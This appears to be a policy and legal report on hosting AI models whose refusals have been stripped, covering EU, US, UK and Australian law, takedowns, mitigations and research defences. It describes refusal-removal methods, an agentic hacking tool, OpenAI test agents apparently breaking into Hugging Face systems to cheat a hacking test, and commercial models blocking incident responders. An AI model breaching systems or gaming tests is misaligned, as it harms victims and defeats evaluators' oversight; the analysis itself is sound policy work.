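The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects a host from liability for its users' files as long as it does not know that they are illegal. Once it knows, it must promptly remove them or block access to keep that protection. Every host must give people an electronic way to report illegal content. A report should include the exact address of the content and the reasons for thinking it illegal. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal content because of a report only if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

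The complaint about the text model would probably fail at this point. Illegal content means material that breaks EU law or a member state's law, and no EU law forbids publishing a language model without refusals. The complainant has shown that the model may be dangerous but has not identified a law that it breaks. A model advertised for criminal hacking is more likely to count as illegal content, because a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally supplying programs designed or adapted primarily for attacks on computers.

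Hugging Face would still have to confirm receipt, consider the complaint carefully and tell the complainant what it decided. If it removed or demoted the model, even only under its own rules, it would have to send the uploader a statement of reasons with the facts, the law or site rule it relied on, and the ways to challenge the decision. Hugging Face owed such an explanation to the uploader whose hacking model it removed in October 2026 if that person was in the EU, but it did not owe one to the journalist who asked.

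The Act also requires hosts to enforce their terms objectively and proportionately, so an uploader whose model is removed has some basis for objecting if a near-identical one stays up. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records a right to outside dispute settlement in Hugging Face's policy, which comes from the Act. A complainant cannot use one notice to make the host search for similar models, because the Act rules out any general duty to monitor what users store.

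### European Union: does removing safeguards make someone a provider?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "providers". Under the current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Giving a model away free can count as placing it on the market, but only "in the course of a commercial activity", so it is doubtful whether a hobbyist who uploads a modified model is a provider.

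Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk.

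Removing refusals with a free tool takes far less computation than this. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion calculations a second would do about 6 × 10^16 in ten minutes, less than 1/500,000 of the lower figure.

Computing power is a poor test of what abliteration does, since a quick edit can make a very capable model much more useful to a criminal. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that removing such a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, but it would have to depart from its own rule of thumb.

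Even then, the new duties would fall on the uploader. A provider must, for example, document its model and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act does not change the Digital Services Act's rules on hosts' liability. A breach by the uploader could make the repository illegal content, but a host could rarely recognise such a breach from a notice.

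### European Union: the new ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned certain systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The date appears in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

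A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make it "without requiring significant technical modification". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards. Someone who removes the refusals from an image-editing system, adds no other safeguard and republishes it commercially could therefore be supplying a prohibited product.

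The original developer's legal position is less clear. If running a free tool for ten minutes is a "significant technical modification", the original developer is probably not liable when others strip the model's refusals. If it is not, developers may need protections that survive such tools, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The preamble softens this a little by asking for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, including as open source.

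The ban also applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model by itself as a component of a system. A Hugging Face Space that digitally undresses people in a browser is clearly a system, but a file of weights with no interface may not be. The distinction matters more to a host than to victims, because a user can connect the weights to an interface at home. The ban covers pictures, sound and similar material, so it would not apply to the text model in the complaint either way.

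An open-source licence does not exempt a system from the ban. The AI Act does exempt systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a repository that anybody can download. Testers have narrower protection under the preamble, by which the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies with it, where national law provides a defence.

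### United States

A host in the United States can usually ignore the complaint without legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have long held that this protection continues after a host is told about harmful material, so the host does not become liable for leaving it up. Section 230 also protects hosts that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable, so the law protects Hugging Face whether it keeps or deletes the text model.

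The protection has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, among others. It is unsettled whether the protection covers a company that runs a model itself, because the company's own computers produce the answer that causes harm. For this reason, Abliteration.ai could be more exposed to liability than Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could be more exposed for a Space than for a stored file.

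Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host avoids damages for users' copyright infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material identified in a valid notice. A host may refuse, but it then loses this protection and may have to defend itself in court, so most hosts remove the material first. Developers may try sending such notices when someone breaks their licence, though it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. The Act also bans tools that bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. A developer might argue that this covers tools for removing safeguards, but the argument looks weak because refusals control what a model answers, not who can open the file.

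US law requires hosts to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms that carry users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither duty requires a host to remove a model that could make such images.

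No federal law requires developers to build refusals into a model, users to leave them in place or hosts to check for them. The demonstration that House members attended in late April 2026 did not change that. Afterwards, in a video reported by WXXI News, Representative Ogles said that such software was available "on kind of the black market right now". That is misleading, because much of it is on well-known public sites and no federal law prohibits publishing it there.

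### United Kingdom

In Britain, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, sexual images of children. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence applies whether someone shares code, weights or access to a running model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

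The wording "made or adapted for use" makes purpose the test, but it does not specify that abuse images must be the only or main purpose. A prosecutor could therefore argue that someone who strips every refusal from an image model has adapted it for this use along with many others. The UK government takes a narrower view in its May 2026 factsheet on the Act, stating that the offence targets people who optimise models specifically to produce abuse images and "will not criminalise AI developers". A court would apply the statute rather than the factsheet, though the narrower reading seems more natural. The offence concerns images, so it would rarely cover a text model, but one adapted to write instructions for an image generator might count as helping to create abuse images.

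A host commits no offence by storing such a tool for a user if it did not know what the tool was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly on finding out. A vague complaint may not be enough to end this protection, because it depends on what the host knows. After a notice with clear evidence, the host would have to remove the tool promptly or risk prosecution.

In late August 2026, the government's legislation site still listed this offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as not in force. A host that receives a notice in December would need to check whether ministers have since brought it into force. Even without the new offence, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to take down illegal content swiftly once someone alerts them to it. That duty would cover actual abuse images in a repository, but generally not a model that could make them, because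 the government created the offence on the grounds that such models were legal.

A parallel offence for tools that make fake intimate images of people appears to be in force already. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, and the law firm DWF lists image generators under intimate image abuse in *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*. The Act also has a 48-hour takedown duty for intimate images, according to the UK government, but that duty covers the images, not the software.

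For hacking tools, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article believing it is likely to be used for computer crime. This test is potentially wider than the one for abuse images, because the supplier need not have designed the article for crime. It would matter much more to the uploader of a model marketed to criminals than to the uploader of a neutral one.

### Australia

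Australia's online safety rules explicitly cover model hubs. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), in force since December 2024, defines a "model distribution platform" as a service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and which lets users upload them. The standard applies to foreign companies to the extent that they serve people in Australia.

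Such a platform's terms must require account holders to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" of an uploaded model being used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone has broken this term, it must enforce the term "in an appropriate way", and in court it must produce evidence of what it did. What counts as appropriate depends on the nature of the material, the likely reduction in risk, and the service's scale and reach.

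The complaint about the text model is the strongest here. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) includes advice to an unnamed service that the rules can cover text, whether or not a computer generated it. Removing a model's refusal to write terrorist propaganda increases the risk that the standard tells uploaders to minimise. Hugging Face would then have to decide whether a warning or gating was enough, or whether it had to remove the model. It would have good grounds for a warning or gating if the model were small and obscure, but weaker grounds if it were popular and capable.

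Under the standard, a hub is not responsible for everything its models produce, because material that someone generates on their own computer is generally not part of the service. Model hubs also do not have to carry out the risk assessments that many other services must. According to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024), the regulator dropped some duties, including one to invest in safety technology, after feedback that they were "disproportionate and infeasible" for some services. A second code, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), has its own category for model hubs and covers material such as pornography.

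There is good evidence that the standard led to the similar duty in Hugging Face's policy. eSafety (2025) announced in November that the company had changed its terms after warnings about models that Australians were misusing to create child sexual exploitation material. A regulator has an interest in taking credit, but Hugging Face's clause uses the standard's phrase "appropriate steps", which supports eSafety's account. However, the policy is dated April 2025, seven months before eSafety described the change as new. Hugging Face may have edited the text without changing the date, or eSafety may have announced an older change.

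eSafety says that the duty applies to all account holders, which counts against reading it as limited to Australian users. The regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if Hugging Face fails to enforce the term. The misuse it described involved image models, including models that undress people, so its approach to a text model without refusals remains untested.

### What a host must remove, and whether education is a defence

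In the EU, Britain, Australia and the United States, a host that knows a repository contains actual child sexual abuse images must remove them. The law is next clearest on tools built to make such images. Under EU law, a host must remove a system that plainly breaks the new ban or lose its protection from liability, and British law will have much the same effect once the offence is in force. Australia requires the host to act on the uploader's breach, which would almost certainly mean removing such a tool. The United States has no equivalent duty to delete a bare model, but a host that knowingly helped an abuser could be prosecuted under federal criminal law.

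Tools for undressing adults are in a similar position in the EU and apparently in Britain. In the United States, a host that receives a copyright notice must remove the material to keep its legal protection. An ordinary text model without safeguards is left to the host's own policy everywhere except Australia, where the host must deal appropriately with an uploader who has not reduced the two listed risks.

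None of these legal systems has a general educational defence for hosting a prohibited tool. The British offence on child abuse image generators has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the regulator Ofcom, but none for teaching or academic research. Ministers can separately authorise organisations to test such tools. A university laboratory would therefore need their permission.

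Some related rules do take education into account. Under the Australian standard, literary, artistic or educational merit is one factor in deciding whether crime or drug material is "without justification". That might protect a page of sample answers about drug chemistry, but the definitions of child exploitation and pro-terror material, the two kinds of material the uploader's duty covers, do not include this test. In Scotland, the 2026 Act gives people who possess a guide to making child abuse images a defence if they can prove a "legitimate reason", but offers no such defence for possessing a generator.

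GitHub's decision to cite educational value as a reason for hosting a removal tool is therefore a policy choice. Outside the categories above, the law does not require the company to justify hosting one.

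## What happens after a repository is removed, and what can a host do instead?

A takedown deletes one copy of a file, and anyone who downloaded it earlier can upload it again under another name or on another site. Removal is therefore a poor way to erase a tool or a model. It might still be worthwhile if casual users don't look for another copy, but there is much less evidence about whether they do.

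### Copies that outlived the original

In 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required step of "toxicity testing". By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The case is good evidence of how quickly people copy a model that interests them, but weaker evidence of what hosts can do, because a missed test gave hosts little reason to look for copies.

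After Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its AI coding tool, it used a copyright request to get more than 8,000 copies and adaptations taken off GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer kept the code available by having AI tools rewrite it in other programming languages. A tool that removes model safeguards would be even easier to rewrite, because researchers published the underlying technique in 2024. A model developer would also struggle to use copyright against Heretic, because Weidmann wrote its code himself.

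The most serious recent case is ARTEX, an attack tool that does not remove safeguards from models. It connects to a language model of the user's choice and directs several AI agents through the stages of breaking into a computer network. Its developer released it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and the FBI says that criminals have used it since at least August. The developer made the repository unavailable on 8 October, according to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026). *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the developer blamed misuse and said there would be no further public versions or support.

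On 13 November the FBI warned that people other than the developer were still uploading and updating copies, and that a commercial version existed. Ten days later, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reported on interviews with several people distributing the tool. Infrawatch, a cybersecurity company, counted more than 130 variants, according to *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

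The use of ARTEX is also easier to trace than that of most software, because its control panel is often exposed to the internet, where scanners can find it. On 5 November the scanning company Censys reported 1,465 exposed panels, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so there are probably far fewer operators than panels. Another company, Check Point, counted 1,608 panels.

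Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, a month after the developer withdrew the tool. The withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but it may have slowed the spread. The October attacks had widely publicized ARTEX, and more people might have installed it if the original had still been online and getting updates. The reported counts all come from after the withdrawal, so they cannot show whether the withdrawal slowed the spread.

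### Heretic's mirror and its closure

By late May 2026, the month of Meta's legal notice, Heretic had a mirror on Codeberg. In a public discussion of how to survive a takedown, the Heretic Project assessed its weak points. The mirror was read-only, so people could copy the code there but not work on it together. Access to models was a bigger weakness, because almost all of them were on Hugging Face. Weidmann was also the only person who could change the main code. The project later put its official releases on a peer-to-peer network, where any volunteer who keeps a copy can supply it to others.

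Each release was only 200 to 300 kilobytes, so storing and sharing it costs almost nothing. Even a small language model's weights take up gigabytes, which somebody has to pay to store and send. Taking down a modified model should therefore inconvenience users more than taking down the tool that made it.

On 28 November 2026 Weidmann himself ended Heretic's development and archived its GitHub repository. Archiving makes a repository read-only, but visitors can still read and copy the code. Ending development may eventually matter more than a takedown would have, because a tool that nobody updates tends to stop working with new models. But other people can take over the updates, as with ARTEX.

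### The friction argument

Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that he objects to making modified models "available to one and all through Hugging Face". His objection applies even if a takedown does not erase the models. On this view, a takedown makes a determined person do some extra work, but it may put off people who are less committed or less skilled.

10a Labs found some support for this in software developers' behavior. Of the GitHub applications it found that use modified models, 43% mention Ollama, whose registry lets people install a model with a single command, and only 14% mention downloading one directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models accounts for 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama's registry offers it by default. Developers evidently prefer whatever is easiest to install. Criminals may be more persistent, though those with little skill probably behave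 similarly.

Takedowns delay users less and less as safeguards become easier to remove. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now remove a model's safeguards, as WXXI News reported. If making a modified model takes ten minutes, deleting the ready-made ones delays many users by about ten minutes. To slow users down much, hosts would have to remove both the models and the tools, and GitHub has said that it won't remove the tools.

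10a Labs concludes that removing an original model "does not meaningfully reduce availability" because other accounts have usually repackaged it already. But it gives limited evidence that those copies survive. It points to a large repackaging account that has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies, and does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. It says copies persist elsewhere but does not count them.

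In the same data, three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, whereas more than a thousand accounts produced the originals. This suggests that Hugging Face could affect far more of the supply by dealing with a few repackagers than by pursuing individual producers. It would have to select files carefully, because one of those three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, of which only about 6% are modified. Much of the repackaging is also automated, so new accounts could probably replace the old ones fairly quickly.

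### Before and after a removal

Nobody appears to have published download or usage figures for a modified language model, or for a safeguard-removal tool, from before and after a host took it down. Weidmann gave a total of 13 million downloads of Heretic-made models in May 2026, and HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot* cites a later figure from him of more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone. Downloads evidently kept growing after the project withdrew its Llama models, but his totals cover models from every developer and every account, so they cannot show whether the withdrawal reduced the use of modified Llama models.

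The closest measurement is of image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models from eight hubs. Each model's description advertised something that the hubs forbid or restrict. Three-quarters were for sexual images, and over a third were for copying characters or other intellectual property, so "harmful" covers a wide range here.

Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, shortly before it banned models of real people. On 24 April, someone copied a large number of these models from Civitai to an archive site that publishes no content policy. April became the busiest month in the data set, and the archive accounted for 62% of the models added that month. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Wang and colleagues also found 997 models that had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the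 archive.

These figures suggest that a rule change won't clear a site, but they count uploads and don't measure how many people used the models. Fewer people may visit the archive than visit Civitai. The count of 997 also leaves out any model that disappeared entirely, since the researchers could only find what was still online, so the share of Civitai's removals that failed cannot be determined.

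Hugging Face could run a better test by using its own records to compare daily downloads of a model and its known copies in the weeks before and after a removal. Downloads are an imperfect measure, partly because automated testing systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. But *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, found that Hugging Face's download figures correlate strongly with all other available usage data.

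Hubs could make removals more effective by sharing fingerprints of the files they have removed, as Wang and colleagues propose. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so each hub could automatically block exact copies, which are common. The researchers found two Hugging Face repositories that held the same 9,982 files, judging by the file names. But people who repackage modified language models compress them into other formats, which changes the fingerprints.

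### Measures short of removal

**Warning labels** inconvenience legitimate users the least, but they work only if somebody applies them. Hugging Face has a label that reads "Not For All Audiences", and GitHub advises people who post risky security research to include a disclaimer. Wang and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories that store files for the image-model archive. Of those that contained the models they had identified, only 11.68% had the label. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, which left visitors and moderators with little information about the contents. A label can also attract the wrong people, which is why the attackers put "uncensored" on infected models.

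**Gating** requires users to log in, accept conditions or wait for approval. This slows down researchers, breaks automatic download scripts and leaves a record that some people would rather not leave. The uploader whose hacking model Hugging Face removed in October 2026 kept another modified GLM-5.3 on the site behind such conditions. A person who intends harm can accept them as easily as anyone else. Approving each request by hand is stricter, but an approved person can still pass the file on, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed. Hugging Face's staff blocked GPT-4chan for this reason. Gating is also weaker when the uploader runs it, because someone who has removed a model's safeguards on purpose has little reason to screen the people who want it.

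**Leaving a repository out of search results and recommendations** is the measure that best fits Woodward's argument, since it affects casual visitors most and leaves the file available to people who have the link. Hugging Face's policy allows it to "unrank" content. This disadvantages uploaders, who may lose their audience without noticing, and people who study modified models and need to find them. It fails when somebody builds an index elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files on Hugging Face to which the image-model archive links directly, so its visitors don't need Hugging Face's search. The people who re-uploaded Civitai's banned celebrity models relied on a similar outside list. But moderators can use these lists too. Hugging Face's staff could follow the archive's links to find the accounts that uploaded the 3,820 files, of which there were only 424.

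**Disabling one-click running** means that visitors must download the model instead of trying it in a browser. Hugging Face did this to GPT-4chan before it blocked the model entirely. The measure most affects people without a powerful computer, such as students, or a journalist who wants to check a claim about a model. Other companies can still run the same file. Wang and colleagues found two commercial services that offered 3,930 of the image models on their own computers, so customers did not have to download them. For language models, 10a Labs' figures on Ollama suggest that dropping a modified model from a registry with one-command installation would discourage more developers than removing a web demonstration, but only the registry's owner can remove a model from it.

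**Identity checks** are more common for closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic use them for the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, while Abliteration.ai has not yet set up robust ones. These checks exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including the independent security researchers who worried about legal threats when GitHub drafted its malware policy. A small research group may also find it hard to prove what it does. For the same inconvenience, the checks protect more against misuse at a hosted service, which can close the account later, than on a model hub, where anyone who passes one check can share the file with anybody.

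**Content classifiers**, filters that run outside the model and check requests and replies, are common in closed products, but filters that come with a downloaded model are easy to leave out. Of the 1,141 complete image models that Wang and colleagues collected, only 45 included the standard safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for switching it off. The researchers therefore want hubs and hosted services to run their own filters, whatever the model's developer has done. This would cover a Hugging Face Space or a service like Abliteration.ai, but not a model that someone runs at home.

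Filters also block legitimate work. Hugging Face's staff found that commercial models refused to process evidence of the break-in to the company's systems. OpenMined treats this as a problem of control, because Hugging Face had the evidence and a capable model existed, but the model's provider decided whether it could be used for this work. Providers could reduce the problem by approving known security teams in advance, though this would require more identity checks.

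Filters don't reliably stop attackers either. ARTEX has no model of its own and often depends on hosted ones, whose providers can inspect the requests. CrowdStrike, a security company, linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean banks by a suspect who also used Anthropic's Claude Code. The FBI estimates that ARTEX-related breaches of South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of 67,000 people. Still, a provider that notices an attack can close the account behind it, which isn't possible when the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

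## Does the educational and research defence hold?

Taking down or restricting a repository inconveniences its legitimate users, so a host has to judge how good their reasons for using it are. GitHub told the Financial Times that code like Heretic has educational value. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, defends it on the grounds that he objects to censorship. Others argue that security workers need modified models, or that the same material is available elsewhere. These arguments need to be assessed separately, since a host could accept one and reject the rest.

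### Publishing attack code

GitHub's defence comes from computer security, where companies such as Tenable argue that defenders should be able to see attack code because attackers already have it. A working exploit lets a company check whether its servers are vulnerable and whether a fix works. Publishing it also pressures organisations that are slow to act.

Disclosing a flaw can be disruptive even when a fix exists. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that developers raced to patch their systems, and that sites around the world went offline on purpose while businesses and governments installed the fix. But every site that installed it was then safe from those two flaws.

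A software patch works because the people who install it are the people at risk, so they have a reason to do it. A modified model cannot be fixed this way. The original developer cannot recall the weights, and the person who holds the model is the one who might misuse it, so they would have no reason to install a repaired version. The people at risk, such as the target of a scam, have nothing they can update to protect themselves.

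More people also learn from exploit code than from modified models. Each company that runs the vulnerable software can use an exploit to check its own systems. A demonstration that someone can strip a model's refusals mainly informs developers and policymakers, who need to see it once for each new model or technique and learn almost nothing from further modified copies.

Part of the security argument holds. Developers can use what they learn before their next release, for instance by filtering the training data or testing a copy without refusals. A company can also use a modified model to find and close holes in its own network. The argument is therefore strongest for hacking and much weaker for poisons, fraud or extremist propaganda, where nobody can issue a patch. The Financial Times' tests included one such case, with questions about a chemical attack.

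### Studying how models refuse

Research on refusals has a better claim to be educational. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that a single internal feature largely controls whether a chat model refuses, across a varied set of open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The models kept nearly all their other abilities after researchers disabled their safeguards. On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, the largest altered model in each family scored within 1.5 points of the original. The exception was a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where these models lost between 1 and 3.5 points. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because the test covers subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which models often decline to discuss.

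Developers need to know this because it means trained refusals are easy to separate from the abilities that make a model dangerous. The researchers also used the finding to study a known trick, in which an attacker gets a model to answer a harmful request by adding a string of apparent nonsense. In one small model, the string suppressed the same feature. Other researchers have since built on the work, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single feature does not fully explain refusal.

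How much a publication adds to knowledge depends on its form. A paper provides the explanation and the evidence. Code lets another laboratory check the result and try it on newer models. Finished weights add the least, because they are a file of numbers that nobody can read, and anyone with the paper and the code can make them. They do save computing time and let several teams test the same copy. Sokhansanj needed other people's modified models because he was studying what people were publishing, but that is a weak reason to publish more of them.

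Researchers can also learn a lot from modified models without sharing them. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the research group FAR.AI measures how much danger a model's safeguards are holding back. It scores a model by multiplying its accuracy on dangerous subjects by how often it complies with dangerous requests. A model that is 80% accurate and complies 5% of the time scores 0.04. If someone removes the safeguards and the model then complies 95% of the time, its score rises to 0.76, although its accuracy is unchanged.

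FAR.AI tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. After it removed the safeguards, the models complied far more often with dangerous biology requests, and the combined score rose with model size. A developer could use such tests to decide whether to publish a model's weights. A research team can run them on its own computers and publish the scores without releasing the altered models.

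In 2024, Arditi and his colleagues considered whether their own paper might do harm. They could alter a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing. They wrote that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards but does not substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by retraining a model on harmful examples. They also warned that the risk could soon become significant as models improved.

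That was a fair judgement of the paper. Heretic came out 17 months later, and by 10a Labs' count, the monthly number of new modified models then almost quadrupled. The paper made Heretic possible, but most people who now remove a model's safeguards never have to read it. Arditi described mixed feelings about modified models to Stokel-Walker, which is reasonable, since one can think the research was worth publishing without approving of everything people have built on it.

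### The break-in at Hugging Face

Safeguards sometimes hinder people defending computer systems. The best-known example is Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. AI agents got into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its models. It had been testing their hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes they broke in to cheat on the test, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

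Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and their safeguards blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

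The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers. Using AI for the analysis, the team finished in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, no attack data or stolen credentials left the company.

Hugging Face almost certainly used an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2. Its disclosure mentions no change to the model's refusals and gives an address under Z.ai's own account, while modified copies normally appear under the accounts of the people who made them. GLM-5.2 may refuse less than Anthropic's models. A downloaded model also runs without the outside filters that companies add to their hosted products, and those filters may have done much of the blocking.

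The episode is therefore good evidence for publishing capable models' weights and for making hosted models less likely to block defenders. It would support removing safeguards only if GLM-5.2 had also refused the work. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an attack, and wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

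Small organisations may find that advice hard to follow. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), so running it takes expensive hardware. A modified copy of the same size would not solve that problem.

The attack is equally weak evidence about the dangers of modified models. At first Hugging Face did not know whether the intruders were using a hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intruders turned out to be GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased OpenAI prototype and possibly other OpenAI models.

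### Security work that needs a modified model

Some security work does require a model that will produce harmful material. In red-teaming, a company pays people to attack its systems to find the weak points before criminals do. Abliteration.ai counts the testing of AI agents among the first areas of strong demand for its service, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). A bank that uses an AI agent may want to know whether somebody could trick the agent into taking unauthorised actions. Testing this would require many manipulative messages, so a model that refuses to write them isn't much help.

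Security firms disagree about whether they need models with their safeguards removed. SC Media reports that some see value in them for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model can be good at writing simulated phishing emails and still refuse requests for help with poisons.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless, so a firm that fine-tunes a model may weaken its safeguards without intending to. Some security work can also be done without removing safeguards. Axios reports that GLM-5.3, in the form its developer tested, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored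 lower.

A firm that wants a modified model can make a private copy in minutes with a free tool such as Heretic. Opponents of takedowns often point out how easy this is, but it also means that professionals have little need for other people's uploads. They still need the tool, so their case is stronger for leaving Heretic on GitHub than for leaving thousands of finished models on Hugging Face.

Abliteration.ai argues that checking customers' identities is a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and warns that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. It is right that identity checks don't reveal what someone intends to do, but they would deter people who don't want their names on record and give investigators somewhere to start after a crime.

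### Freedom from censorship

Weidmann told NPR that "there's too much power in AI" and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, it will "lock in power structure forever". Developers can use their own models without the limits they impose on everyone else, and the very large number of people subject to those limits have no say in them. On this view, someone who removes the refusals from a model on their own computer is only taking back a decision that the developer should not have made for them.

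This argument does not depend on anyone learning anything, so it is not an educational claim. A host that accepts it should also accept modified models with no research use. Rejecting it would still allow a host to keep Heretic's source code online for people to study.

The defence is most persuasive when a model refuses lawful and harmless requests. For example, users have a good reason to undo training that makes a model avoid criticising a government. The defence is much less persuasive for requests about poisons, because other people would bear the risk. Weidmann compares AI models to search engines, but search engines also exclude some material, including child abuse images.

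The tool also removes refusals of every kind, so a person who only wants frank answers about politics gets a model that will also discuss how to hurt people. Weidmann might reply that nobody can be trusted to choose which refusals should stay. That is a serious objection to letting a few companies choose, but it doesn't follow that no refusal is justified.

Removing refusals also does less to spread power than Weidmann suggests. The most capable models are closed, so Heretic cannot modify them. Publishing a model's weights already gives outsiders most of its capabilities, and Heretic adds only the answers the model would have refused to give. Some of those refusals were mistakes that people are right to want removed, but others covered the requests that developers had the best reasons to refuse.

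### Already available

Eric Hartford, an early maker of uncensored models, argued to 404 Media that the information was already available. Facts about poisons are in textbooks, and modified models are on several sites. Deleting a copy from one host inconveniences honest users, while a criminal can get the same model elsewhere. This argument appeals to hosts because it means they don't have to judge anyone's purpose.

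Help from a model can be more dangerous than information in a book, because a reader can ask follow-up questions and get answers fitted to their situation. Samuel Hunter, the NCITE scientist, worries more about encouragement, which a textbook cannot give in response to a reader's plans. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, which might lead an isolated person further. His evidence comes from demonstrations, and he did not describe a case in which this had happened.

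The argument also gets weaker as models improve. Older models without safeguards mostly repeated what people had already written, but GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, some of which may not have existed before.

Even if modified models are easy to find elsewhere, that doesn't show that a repository is educational. It affects only how much a takedown would achieve. Researchers would also lose little when one host deletes its copies, because they could find others. Noam Schwartz of Alice agrees in The Irish Times that "the genie is out of the bottle", but he concludes that society needs to prepare.

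### The critics

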